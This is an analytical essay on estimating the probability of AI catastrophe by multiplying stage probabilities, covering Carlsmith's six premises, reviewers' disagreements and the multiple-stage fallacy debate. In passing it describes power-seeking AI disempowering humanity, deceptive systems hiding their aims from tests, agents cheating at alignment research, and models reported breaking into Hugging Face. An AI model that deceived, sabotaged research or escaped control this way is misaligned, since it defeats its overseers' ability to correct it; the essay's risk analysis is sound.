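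A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the end of human control. He gives the fifth premise 40% because the world might respond effectively after damage on that scale, though he is far from sure that it would.

He then adds perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that the chain leaves out, an adjustment he calls unprincipled. For example, a developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though it did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. The adjustment doesn't cover people misusing AI, or misaligned systems that do damage without seeking power.

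He acknowledges that his numbers are uncertain. Low and high guesses for each premise give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The agreement with his original estimate is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

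In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He updated only the total in the report, so a reader can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Modest increases in several premises could have produced the change. For example, if he had raised the first five to 80%, 90%, 50%, 75% and 45%, increases of between 5 and 15 percentage points, and left the sixth alone, the product would have risen to 11.5%.

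### Moving the closing event earlier

The running product of Carlsmith's probabilities in the table shows roughly how much the estimate depends on the choice of closing event. If that event is permanent disempowerment, whether or not it counts as an existential catastrophe, the sixth premise drops out and the figure is 5.4%. If it is a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI, the fifth premise drops out as well and the figure is 13.5%, more than two and a half times the probability he gave for existential catastrophe.

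If the safe period ends when a dangerous capability arrives, the last four premises no longer matter. The second matters only in part, because somebody has to build the system but needn't have a strong incentive to do so. Assuming that strong incentives are enough to get a feasible system built, the probability that the safe period ends by 2070 is between 52% and 65%. A planner who quotes 5% for that probability could therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more, even if every estimate behind the 5% is right.

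The chain is less useful if the safe period ends with a loss of trust in AI-produced research. An estimator could keep something like the third premise but would have to replace the rest with new stages: a developer uses a misaligned system for alignment research, the system does subtly bad work, and the reviewers miss it. These stages don't require a trillion dollars of damage, and they may not require a system that outperforms the best humans at anything. His figures for the later premises can't be carried over to them.

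An estimator interested in early closing events also has to decide whether "deployed" in the fourth premise covers a model running inside its developer's own research cluster. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were in a test environment.

The estimate is also partly circular. How hard it is to build a safe APS system, compared with a dangerous one, depends on how much alignment research has been done by then. If AI systems do much of that research, this relative difficulty depends on how long the window stays open, which is what the estimator is trying to estimate. The simplest solution is to choose an assumption about the research in advance, for example that it continues at its present pace, and to state it with the result.

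All these figures are for 2070, but most people planning research want to know about the next few years. An earlier deadline lowers the probability of the first stage, because fewer systems will be feasible by then. It may raise the probability of the third, since researchers would have had less time to make safe systems easier to build. The estimator therefore has to reassess every stage for the new date.

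### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft and published probabilities from twelve of them (21 superforecasters later answered nearly the same questions). Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to above 77%, which is a factor of nearly four million. The separate premises show where the difference comes from. These are the figures of three reviewers alongside the original ones, with the premises in the same order as before:

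| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe systems much harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

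Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than the original one. Nearly the whole gap comes from the third premise, where his figure is 400 times lower, and the fifth, where it is 80 times lower. He gives APS systems a higher chance of being feasible by 2070 than the original estimate did, so forecasts of faster AI progress would do little to change his total. He agrees that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but he doubted that it would be permanent, and he wanted a more positive argument that capable systems would tend to seek power at all.

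Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as the original on the three middle premises. He expected APS systems to take longer, and he thought correction would be relatively easy with many competing developers and help from AI. He also thought that systems nobody managed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, or possibly better. Each of these three differences is a factor of about two or three, and together they multiply to a factor of ten.

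Apart from Thorstad, every reviewer who gave a figure for the second premise put it between 50% and 90%. Estimates of the fifth vary much more, and it is the largest source of difference between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who put it at 20% and 95% respectively. The fifth premise concerns whether people could still regain control after AI systems had done enormous damage. Evidence on that would narrow the overall range far more than evidence on incentives.

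The estimates in the first column are the most out of date. Several reviewers gave low figures because they expected APS systems to take many decades. Since then, OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra above its highest threshold for cyber capability, and hacking is on the list of tasks that bring power. That doesn't prove that the system meets the whole definition, but few people would now say 25% for 2070. If both men had put the first premise at 100%, Aschenbrenner's figures would multiply to 2.1% and Kokotajlo's to 57%. The ratio between them would fall from 84 to 27, so most of their disagreement would remain even after APS systems arrived.

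Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gives overall. The reviewers did not have to use the product as their total. The other 21 points may be his allowance for catastrophes outside the chain, or he may not have trusted the multiplication. Eli Lifland's figures do multiply to his total of 30%, and he gives 35% to 40% for existential catastrophe through AI by any route. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he complains that breaking the risk down into stages may push readers towards estimates that are too low. Nate Soares, who gave three figures instead of six and arrived at more than 77%, calls the original estimate much too low in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

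### Why an uncertain product is skewed

Each of these people gave a single number per premise, though none of them can have been sure of it. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that this uncertainty matters more than people realise. The economist surveyed 42 readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic, using questions that were adapted from the six premises and assumed that artificial general intelligence is invented. Multiplying the respondents' average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control system causes a catastrophe.

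The author then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there ought to be many. About half the products were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or higher. The headline figure for the whole set was 1.6%.

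The results bunch at the low end because a high probability can't offset a low one when they are multiplied. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth stage at 100% leaves that unchanged. One very low draw makes the whole route improbable, and any of the six draws could be that low.

The effect is easy to see with two independent stages, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely combinations:

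- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The median, the middle value, is 9%. The mean is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4, or 25%. With six such stages the median is about 0.07% and the mean about 1.6%, so the ratio of mean to median grows as the chain gets longer. In the six-stage case, it is true both that the risk is probably below 0.1% and that the overall chance of the event is about 1.6%.

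For most decisions, the mean is the right number to use. A commenter on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* imagines a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, when your chance of winning is either 1% or 49% and you don't know which. Your overall chance is the mean, 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The essay's headline figure uses the geometric mean of the odds, which would put your chance at about 9% and lead you to turn the bet down.

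Another commenter found the same problem in the essay's own results. The simulation implies a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, more than the headline estimate of 1.6%.

The mean of the simulated products was 9.65%. Nearly all of the drop from 9.65% to 1.6% comes from choosing a different kind of average. The rest of the drop, from 18.7% to 9.65%, comes mainly from how the author averaged the respondents' answers to each question. Uncertainty about independent stages does not lower the mean. In the two-stage example, an estimator who wrote 50% for each stage would also get 25%.

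Linked uncertainties change the mean, usually upwards. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes both stages 90% likely or both 10% likely, with equal odds. The product is then either 81% or 1%, and its mean is 41%. The chain rule gives the same answer. The first stage has a 50% chance of happening, and if it does, the 90% case is probably the true one. The conditional probability of the second stage is therefore 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 is 41%. An estimator who leaves the second stage at 50% has not conditioned on the first.

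The simulation combines one person's answer to the first question with a different person's answer to the second. This is a serious problem because real respondents tend to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Kokotajlo, for instance, is above the original figure on all six premises. A commenter pointed out that multiplying each respondent's own answers tends to give a larger result than the simulation does, as one would expect if the answers are correlated. The author accepts that the method fails when the stages are correlated. The method is also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and the headline estimate rose to about 7% when the author removed some of them.

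The essay's defence of looking at the whole spread, not just the average, is stronger than its headline claim. The author compares the situation to buying a house in a street where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. If you knew only the average risk, you might buy expensive insurance, but if you knew about the electrician, you would first find out whether he wired your house, and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. Similarly, if the chance that the window closes within five years is either 1% or 81%, it may be worth spending months finding out which before choosing between a quick research project and a slow one.

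But the spread has to correspond to something people could find out. If half the respondents to a survey say 10% and half say 90%, this shows that they disagree, but not that there are two kinds of world or that any investigation would tell us which we are in. In the electrician example, the fact to find out is whether the electrician did the wiring. It is not clear what the equivalent fact would be for several of the six premises.

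### Finding the link to break

People can use the overall probability to judge how worried to be, and the separate stages to decide where to act. Halving the probability of any stage halves the product, provided that the later conditional probabilities stay the same. An organisation can therefore look for the stage whose probability is easiest to halve, even if another stage has a higher one. Nobody can do much about whether APS systems become feasible by 2070, or about whether permanent disempowerment would be bad. Testing before deployment and plans for regaining control are easier to change.

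The same arithmetic shows how much each stage could still raise the total. If the incentives stage went from 80% to certainty, the original 5% would rise to only 6.4%. If it became certain that safe systems are much harder to build, the total would rise to about 13%. In the misuse chain of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, even extensive AI help with the steps that need knowledge may barely raise the total while the physical steps remain very hard. Automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some of those physical steps into problems that AI can help with, and the total might then rise quickly. Progress in laboratory automation may therefore be a better warning sign for this route than another improvement in a model's knowledge of biology.

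The survey and the reviews both point to regaining control as a stage that deserves particular attention. Survey respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that a misbehaving system would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with an average of 57% for all respondents. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two groups' totals. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that asking about containment would reveal more about the level of risk than asking about any other stage.

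An intervention at one stage can also change the stages after it. Suppose that out of 100 hypothetical misaligned systems, 80 are clumsy and 20 are good at hiding their aims. People fail to correct 10% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the deceptive ones, leaving 24 uncorrected. A better test then stops 60 of the clumsy systems before release and none of the deceptive ones. Only 40 systems are now released, and an estimator who leaves the chance of failed correction at 24% will expect about 10 of them to go uncorrected. There will be 18, because half of the released systems are now deceptive, which raises the chance of failed correction to 45%.

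## The charge of the multiple-stage fallacy and the replies

Soares and Lifland suspect that dividing a risk into stages leads people to underestimate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He picked a post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as an especially bad example, so Kaufman quoted his description and replied to it point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

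Yudkowsky thinks multiple-stage estimates usually go wrong in three ways. Estimators multiply probabilities without properly assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the final probability as small as they want, even if somebody else assigns the numbers. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

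People easily underestimate how much those middling numbers lower the product. Suppose a forecast has a 90% chance of coming true and somebody divides it into ten stages. The stages must average about 99% each for the product to be 90%. Few people feel comfortable assigning 99% ten times in a row. If they assign 90% to each stage, the product is 35%, and if they assign 80%, it is 11%.

### Nate Silver and the six stages of doom

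Yudkowsky's main example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In the summer of 2015, Silver's site FiveThirtyEight described "six stages of doom" that awaited the campaign. The site first gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination, and Silver still put it at 12 or 13% in early January 2016, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Trump won the nomination a few months later.

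Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably did not condition properly. One of the later hurdles was to collect enough delegates between March and June. Silver should have estimated the chance of this for a Trump who had already beaten expectations up to March. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead imagined the Trump of 2015, whom he expected to collapse.

Silver explained the failure differently. "We made a big mistake," he wrote in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The mistake was to base the early forecasts on subjective odds rather than a statistical model. Stating those odds as percentages made them look more precise than they were. Silver and his team had too little data for a formal model because the present system for choosing nominees dates only from 1972. He still thought the historical evidence had made Trump an underdog, but not enough of one to justify 2%.

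Silver also thought he had over-learned a lesson from the previous election, when he accused experts of overconfidence for writing off another Republican outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. If that experience made Silver too dismissive of Trump, he may have settled on a low estimate first and used the six stages only to rationalise it. A single guess with no stages might have been just as wrong.

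In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), the rival forecaster Sam Wang mostly accepts Silver's account and mentions Silver's claim that he should have started from 10 to 12%. Over six stages, an average of 52% per stage gives a total of about 2%, while an average of 69% gives about 11%. Somebody who is a little too doubtful at every stage can therefore be wrong by a factor of five or more in total, without any individual number looking unreasonable.

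One nomination cannot show that a method is bad, as Silver points out. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The January figure is arguably more damaging, because by then Silver had seen Trump last for months and didn't have to imagine it. Wang argues in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* that Trump was recognisable as a serious contender by January and almost certain to win by early February. Silver's case illustrates well what Yudkowsky has in mind, but it is weak evidence that people who multiply stages usually get wrong answers.

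### Drifting towards 1 in 2ⁿ

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the charge to Carlsmith's six premises about permanent disempowerment by AI. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, their overall estimate will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) for six stages and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worries that the report's probabilities mostly result from this tendency.

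The match with the geometric mean is probably a coincidence. Carlsmith's six figures average about 61%, not 50%. If he had guessed 50% for every premise, the total in his shorter, three-premise version would have been eight times the original. It was slightly lower than the original, at 4.6%, though he already knew his first answer by then.

Soares ran a similar check on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, and they did, with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiplying to about 69%. He concludes that even he doesn't raise his later numbers enough, and that his real estimate is higher than either total.

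This result suggests that the number of stages explains little of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. On the same six premises, Soares gets 69% and Carlsmith 5%, a ratio of more than 13. Two premises account for a factor of about five: that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones (90% against 40%), and that people fail to regain control after a trillion dollars of damage (95% against 40%). Soares could answer that the fallacy is what keeps Carlsmith's figures for those two premises low. Judging that answer requires examining the reasons for the figures.

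The same habit produces high numbers when any one of several things is enough. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one is 7 in 8 with three things and 63 in 64 with six. Soares raises this because Carlsmith had also written a positive version of his argument, in which humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. That version gives about 95%, which only restates the original 5%, so it doesn't reassure Soares. Carlsmith replied that he meant it to help with a different problem, which is that some people give low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them because they think scepticism is more virtuous. A positive version lets them check whether they are doing that.

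### What the earlier stages reveal

Poor conditioning is the hardest of the three problems to avoid, because an estimator can know the rule and still break it. Suppose we add a third stage to the earlier example, in which a common cause makes every stage 90% likely or every stage 10% likely, with equal odds.

If three stages each had a 50% probability and were independent, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. If a common cause made each stage 90% likely in half of the cases and 10% likely in the other half, and the stages were otherwise independent, the probability of all three would be 72.9% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) in the first half and 0.1% in the second. The average is 36.5%, almost three times as high as under independence.

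| Number of stages | All hold, if independent | All hold, with the common cause | Last stage, given all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 82% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 89% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 90% |

Most of the learning happens at the first stage. The correct estimates for three stages are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to about 36%. An estimator who understands the principle but adjusts too cautiously might write 50%, 60% and 70%. Those estimates look conditional, but they multiply to 21%, a little over half the correct figure.

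Yudkowsky suspects that this timidity is normal, because people update much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. Soares adds that a list of stages is itself a kind of theory. If the first two stages happen as predicted, the reasoning behind the list probably has some merit, and the later stages deserve much more confidence than they first seemed to. He wants the later probabilities to become so high that dividing the claim into more stages can't lower the total any further.

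But conditioning doesn't always raise the later probabilities. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth is that they disempower almost everyone. Damage on that scale would be evidence that the systems are formidable, which makes the fifth premise more likely, but it would also frighten people into acting against them, which makes it less likely.

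Soares thinks the first effect dominates. He expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he doubts there will be much of a warning. He also doesn't expect people to use a warning well. His example is COVID-19, which he describes as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted that it would not end gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous to study them.

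Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, and said he had been thinking about raising his figure for the fifth premise because the two kinds of disaster may be more correlated than he had assumed. But he pointed out that the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions despite doing far less damage than the pandemic. He also thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before being brought under control, the public response could include research bans and threats of war against countries that build large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thinks it is too narrow a target for AI to hit.

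In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after incidents far smaller than any of these. This is only modest evidence for Carlsmith's side, because the pauses lasted days or weeks, and regaining control from a system that is winning would take much more than a pause.

### Survival as a conjunction

Soares's remedy is to write out the opposite outcome as a conjunction too. An estimator should list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, multiply those probabilities, and then try to reconcile the result with the estimate for catastrophe. Shortening the original list of stages isn't enough, nor is restating it as a list of ways to survive.

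Soares gives an example with three conditions for humanity to be alive in 2070. There must be at least 20 years to prepare, alignment must turn out to be fairly easy, and the research community must take it seriously and be competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these are not his own numbers. He uses them to show that the same modest uncertainty that makes catastrophe look unlikely can also make survival look unlikely.

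Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that survival doesn't require all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a fairly incompetent research community might succeed if the problem is easy enough. So the 22.5% is the probability that all three hold, and the chance of surviving when any of them fails has to be added to it.

This objection is right, and it makes the exercise more useful. Suppose that humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 20% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.775 × 20%, or 38%. To reach the 95% implied by Carlsmith's original estimate, the chance of surviving without all three conditions would have to be about 94%. Anyone who accepts both Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and the figures in Soares's example must therefore believe that humanity would very probably survive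 even with too little time, a hard problem or an incompetent research community. Some people do believe that, but it is a much more specific claim than "the risk is 5%", and others can argue with it.

Lifland has a related complaint. Good board game players often think about win conditions, meaning positions from which they would be confident of winning. He thinks people should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe stays very unlikely, but Carlsmith's premises are about whether a catastrophe will happen. The choice of framing should make no difference in theory, but Lifland thinks Carlsmith's leads readers to picture one AI system and ask whether it will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether everybody who could deploy such a system will avoid doing so.

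The number of developers can make a big difference. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%. A reader who pictures a typical developer will answer 10%. Carlsmith replied that a full account of winning would include many things outside his report, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. Lifland agreed that this would make the project harder, but thought it was still important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

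Soares's remedy works better for the window than for survival. It is disputable whether humanity needs 20 years to prepare, but an estimator can define the window so that certain conditions are necessary. For example, the window might count as open in three years only if no developer has built a catastrophically dangerous system, people can still check the alignment research that AI systems produce, and researchers still have access to those systems. With illustrative conditional probabilities of 70%, 85% and 90%, the chance that the window is still open is about 54%, so the chance that it has closed is about 46%. An estimator who followed a single route to catastrophe and got 6% then has to explain the difference. Part of the explanation will be that there are several routes, and part may be that a catastrophe happens later than the arrival of a dangerous system.

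Adopting only the conjunctive account of survival would be a mistake. It can have the same middling numbers and unnecessary conditions as the other account, and it would replace a bias towards optimism with one towards pessimism. The two accounts describe the same future, so when they disagree, at least one of their numbers is wrong. Averaging the two totals gives a compromise but doesn't correct that number.

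### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities is valid however many stages there are. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly misleading, and people sometimes use it as if it refuted any argument with several steps. A critic who makes the charge should be able to say which probability is too low or which stage is unnecessary.

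Kaufman defends himself on these grounds. His post was about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them). He had listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the chance that none of them would. Yudkowsky called the result ridiculous and said the post made the first two mistakes at great length.

Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. For example, the company that stores the bodies would collapse if society did, so his figure for the company's failure covered only futures in which society survives. He also considered it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived mind would be too expensive, because a civilisation advanced enough to get that far would probably have very cheap computers.

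He also rejects the charge that he missed alternatives. He saw one main path to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving the body itself at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are so toxic. He was not looking for an excuse to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

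He does concede that his first attempt suffered from middling numbers. It had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine having truly seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman's best argument for the method in general is that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, a company lists the steps they must take and estimates the share who complete each one. This is called a conversion funnel. Kaufman says such forecasts do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly.

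The comparison supports the arithmetic but gives less support to forecasts of AI. A company can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. This rate is conditional because it leaves out everyone who gave up earlier, and it reflects the greater keenness of those who remain. For most stages on the way to an AI catastrophe there is nothing to count, so an estimator has to imagine being surprised by the earlier stages, which Yudkowsky says people do badly. Kaufman himself thought that two failures were too few to judge the method by, and asked readers for more examples of people using it well or badly.

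Some of the stages that end the window are closer to a funnel, because their rates can be measured. Chen and colleagues counted how often Anthropic's agents cheated at alignment research, and developers can count the breakout attempts their monitoring catches. These rates are more trustworthy than a guess about regaining control from a superintelligence, although rates measured on today's models may not hold for later ones.

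Carlsmith's defence is that some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. Suppose somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Several unrelated things would have to happen, so you should multiply their probabilities even though the answer is tiny. Very specific forecasts about technology can also be conjunctive, though less obviously. So no rule about the number of stages works, and he thinks dividing an argument in the right places takes judgement. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least about three premises: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

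He also suggests that if one hidden factor drives several stages, forecasters should treat it as a stage itself. In Silver's case, the factor may have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster could have estimated the chance that this was true, then Trump's chance of winning the nomination if it was and if it was not. In the three-stage example above, this gives 50% × 72.9% + 50% × 0.1% = 36.5%, and the forecaster doesn't have to work out that the later stages should be 82% and 89%.

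For AI, the factors Carlsmith suggests are a very fast rise in capabilities, general incompetence in how society responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. The last factor can link how easy alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives in an estimator's mind, even if the two have little to do with each other in the world. The same person made predictions about both, so if one comes true, the other becomes more believable. A probability that expresses someone's uncertainty has to account for such links too.

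Pessimists can commit the fallacy too. The plan to have each AI model help align the next works only if every handover is sound, and multiplying a 95% chance for each of ten handovers gives about a 60% chance of success. A critic could make the plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. But the handovers all depend on whether the methods for checking a model work. If there is a 95% chance that they do, and every handover is sound when they do, the plan has at least a 95% chance of success, however many handovers it takes. The true chance is probably between these two estimates, because a method that works on one model may stop working on a much more capable one.

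### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

More recently, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He agrees that the danger is serious but not that catastrophe is nearly certain. He names five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have failed.

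| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

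Bentham's Bulldog finds 2.6% frighteningly high for such an outcome. He denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he conditioned each figure on the failure of the earlier protections. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they fail to multiply the probabilities an argument depends on. He contrasts his case with Silver's, in which Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through the first three. Bentham's Bulldog sees no guarantee that everyone dies, even if AI systems are misaligned and there is no useful warning.

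Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate suffers from all three parts of the fallacy, and that people can tell themselves they are conditioning without actually doing it. He objects especially to a passage in which Bentham's Bulldog recommends taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without relying on its details. Harms thinks this makes no sense in the middle of a chain, where the estimator is supposed to imagine a very particular world in which several unusual things have already happened.

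He shows the problem with an example that goes the other way. Suppose that to survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each year, starting with 2026. Somebody with no special knowledge of 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving that year. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. But humanity would reach 2093 only after surviving the previous 67 years, and by then people would have learned a great deal about whether AI was going to kill them.

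The charge of poor conditioning is strongest against the estimates in the middle of the table. If ordinary training fails to make superintelligent agents safe, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which should reduce his confidence in the better methods. If those fail too, the systems may be good at concealing their goals, which makes a visible near miss less likely. Lowering the third figure from 70% to 50% and the fourth from 60% to 40% raises the total from 2.6% to 6.5%. He can reply that a visible failure of ordinary training would make people work much harder on the better methods. This could well be true, but he would have to argue that the extra work outweighs the evidence that alignment is harder than he expected.

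Harms is partly right that Bentham's Bulldog missed alternatives. Harms lists the misuse of AI by people, a gradual loss of human power as AI outcompetes everyone, and dangers that nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog did consider misuse, and he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by means other than misalignment at about 8%. His 2.6% estimate covers only misalignment, so it is a misreading to quote it as his estimate of the total danger.

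Another of Harms's points is more awkward for Bentham's Bulldog. Before publishing, Harms checked his understanding of the five stages with Bentham's Bulldog, who agreed that the second means the large majority of powerful AI systems end up aligned. Harms argues that a single power-hungry system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, for example if it could threaten humanity with a weapon capable of killing all existing life. If defending against such a weapon is much harder than attacking with it, the second stage can succeed as described and the catastrophe can still happen. This is the same problem Lifland raises, since the stage concerns most systems when it should concern all of them.

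The evidence for middling numbers is ambiguous. The five chances of failure average 48%, so the total is close to the 3.1% that five coin flips would give. But the individual figures range from 30% to 90%, and Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons for each. As with Carlsmith's 5%, a total near a power of one half is a reason to recheck the numbers, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Neither side has shown that the other's final number is unreasonable. Much of their disagreement is about present AI systems, which Harms thinks only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Anyone who believes this would put the second stage much lower than 70%, whether or not they accept the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy.

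Using this estimate to work out how long the window will last would be circular, as it would be with Carlsmith's. Bentham's Bulldog gives 70% in the third row partly because he expects AI to be able to help with alignment research for years. His low probability of catastrophe therefore already assumes a fairly long window.

### Testing a chain

An estimator can use a few checks to tell a sound chain from a faulty one. The checks take longer than the multiplication, and none requires an opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

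1. **Try to finish the route without each stage.** If a believable story skips a stage, widen the stage or add the probability of the exceptions. A trillion dollars of damage is a doubtful stage for this reason, because an AI system could take control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, and do little visible damage on the way.
2. **Write down what each stage would teach you.** Before giving a number to the fourth stage, describe the world in which the first three have happened and say what must have been true for them to happen. If the fourth number is the same as it would have been without this exercise, there should be a reason. Where one factor keeps coming up, make it a stage and work out the total with and without it.
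3. **Change the number of stages.** Merge six into three, or split three into six, and estimate them again. The total should stay roughly the same. It is better to give the second version to people who have not seen the first, since an estimator who remembers the old answer will tend to reproduce it.
4. **Write the opposite outcome as a conjunction.** For the window, list what has to hold for it to stay open, and compare the result with the estimate of its closing. If the two don't add up to 100%, find the number responsible before using either of them.

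A chain that passes all four can still give the wrong answer, because the estimator may be mistaken about AI. If the chain fails one, the critic can point to a particular stage, and the estimator can correct that stage without giving up the method.

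## What experiments show about judging compound events

Accusing someone of the multiple-stage fallacy involves a psychological claim, that dividing an event into stages usually makes people's estimates of its probability too low. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people judge compound events, which are made up of several simpler ones, and one early finding seems to contradict this claim.

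### Bets on several events at once

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between two gambles, one on a single event and one on a series of such events. Their choices supported her hypothesis that people judge the probability of a compound event to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it is. They overestimated the probability of conjunctions and underestimated the probability of disjunctions.

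This mistake is easy to make. Suppose 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and you win by drawing a red one seven times in a row, putting it back each time. Every draw looks safe, but the chance of winning is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If 10% of the marbles are red and you need at least one red in seven draws, your chance is about 52%, even though each draw looks unpromising.

The finding that people overestimate conjunctions doesn't show that Carlsmith's 5% is more likely to be too high than too low, because he was doing a different task. Someone who bets on the marbles knows the chance of each draw and only has to combine them. Carlsmith had to guess his six figures, and then he multiplied them, which adds no error. Multiplying avoids the error Bar-Hillel found, but it compounds any errors in the inputs, which are what Yudkowsky is complaining about.

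Both errors can affect estimates of the same event. The chance of the seven red draws is 48%. Someone who judges it by feel might say 70%, and someone who doesn't know what is in the bag might guess 80% for each draw, multiply, and get 21%.

The bets are therefore a reason to write the stages down. Carlsmith makes a similar point in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim undivided can hide how conjunctive it is. The bets also suggest that people will underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes closes the window if they judge it as a whole. With six independent routes at 20% each, the chance is 74%, but people's guesses will tend to be too close to 20%.

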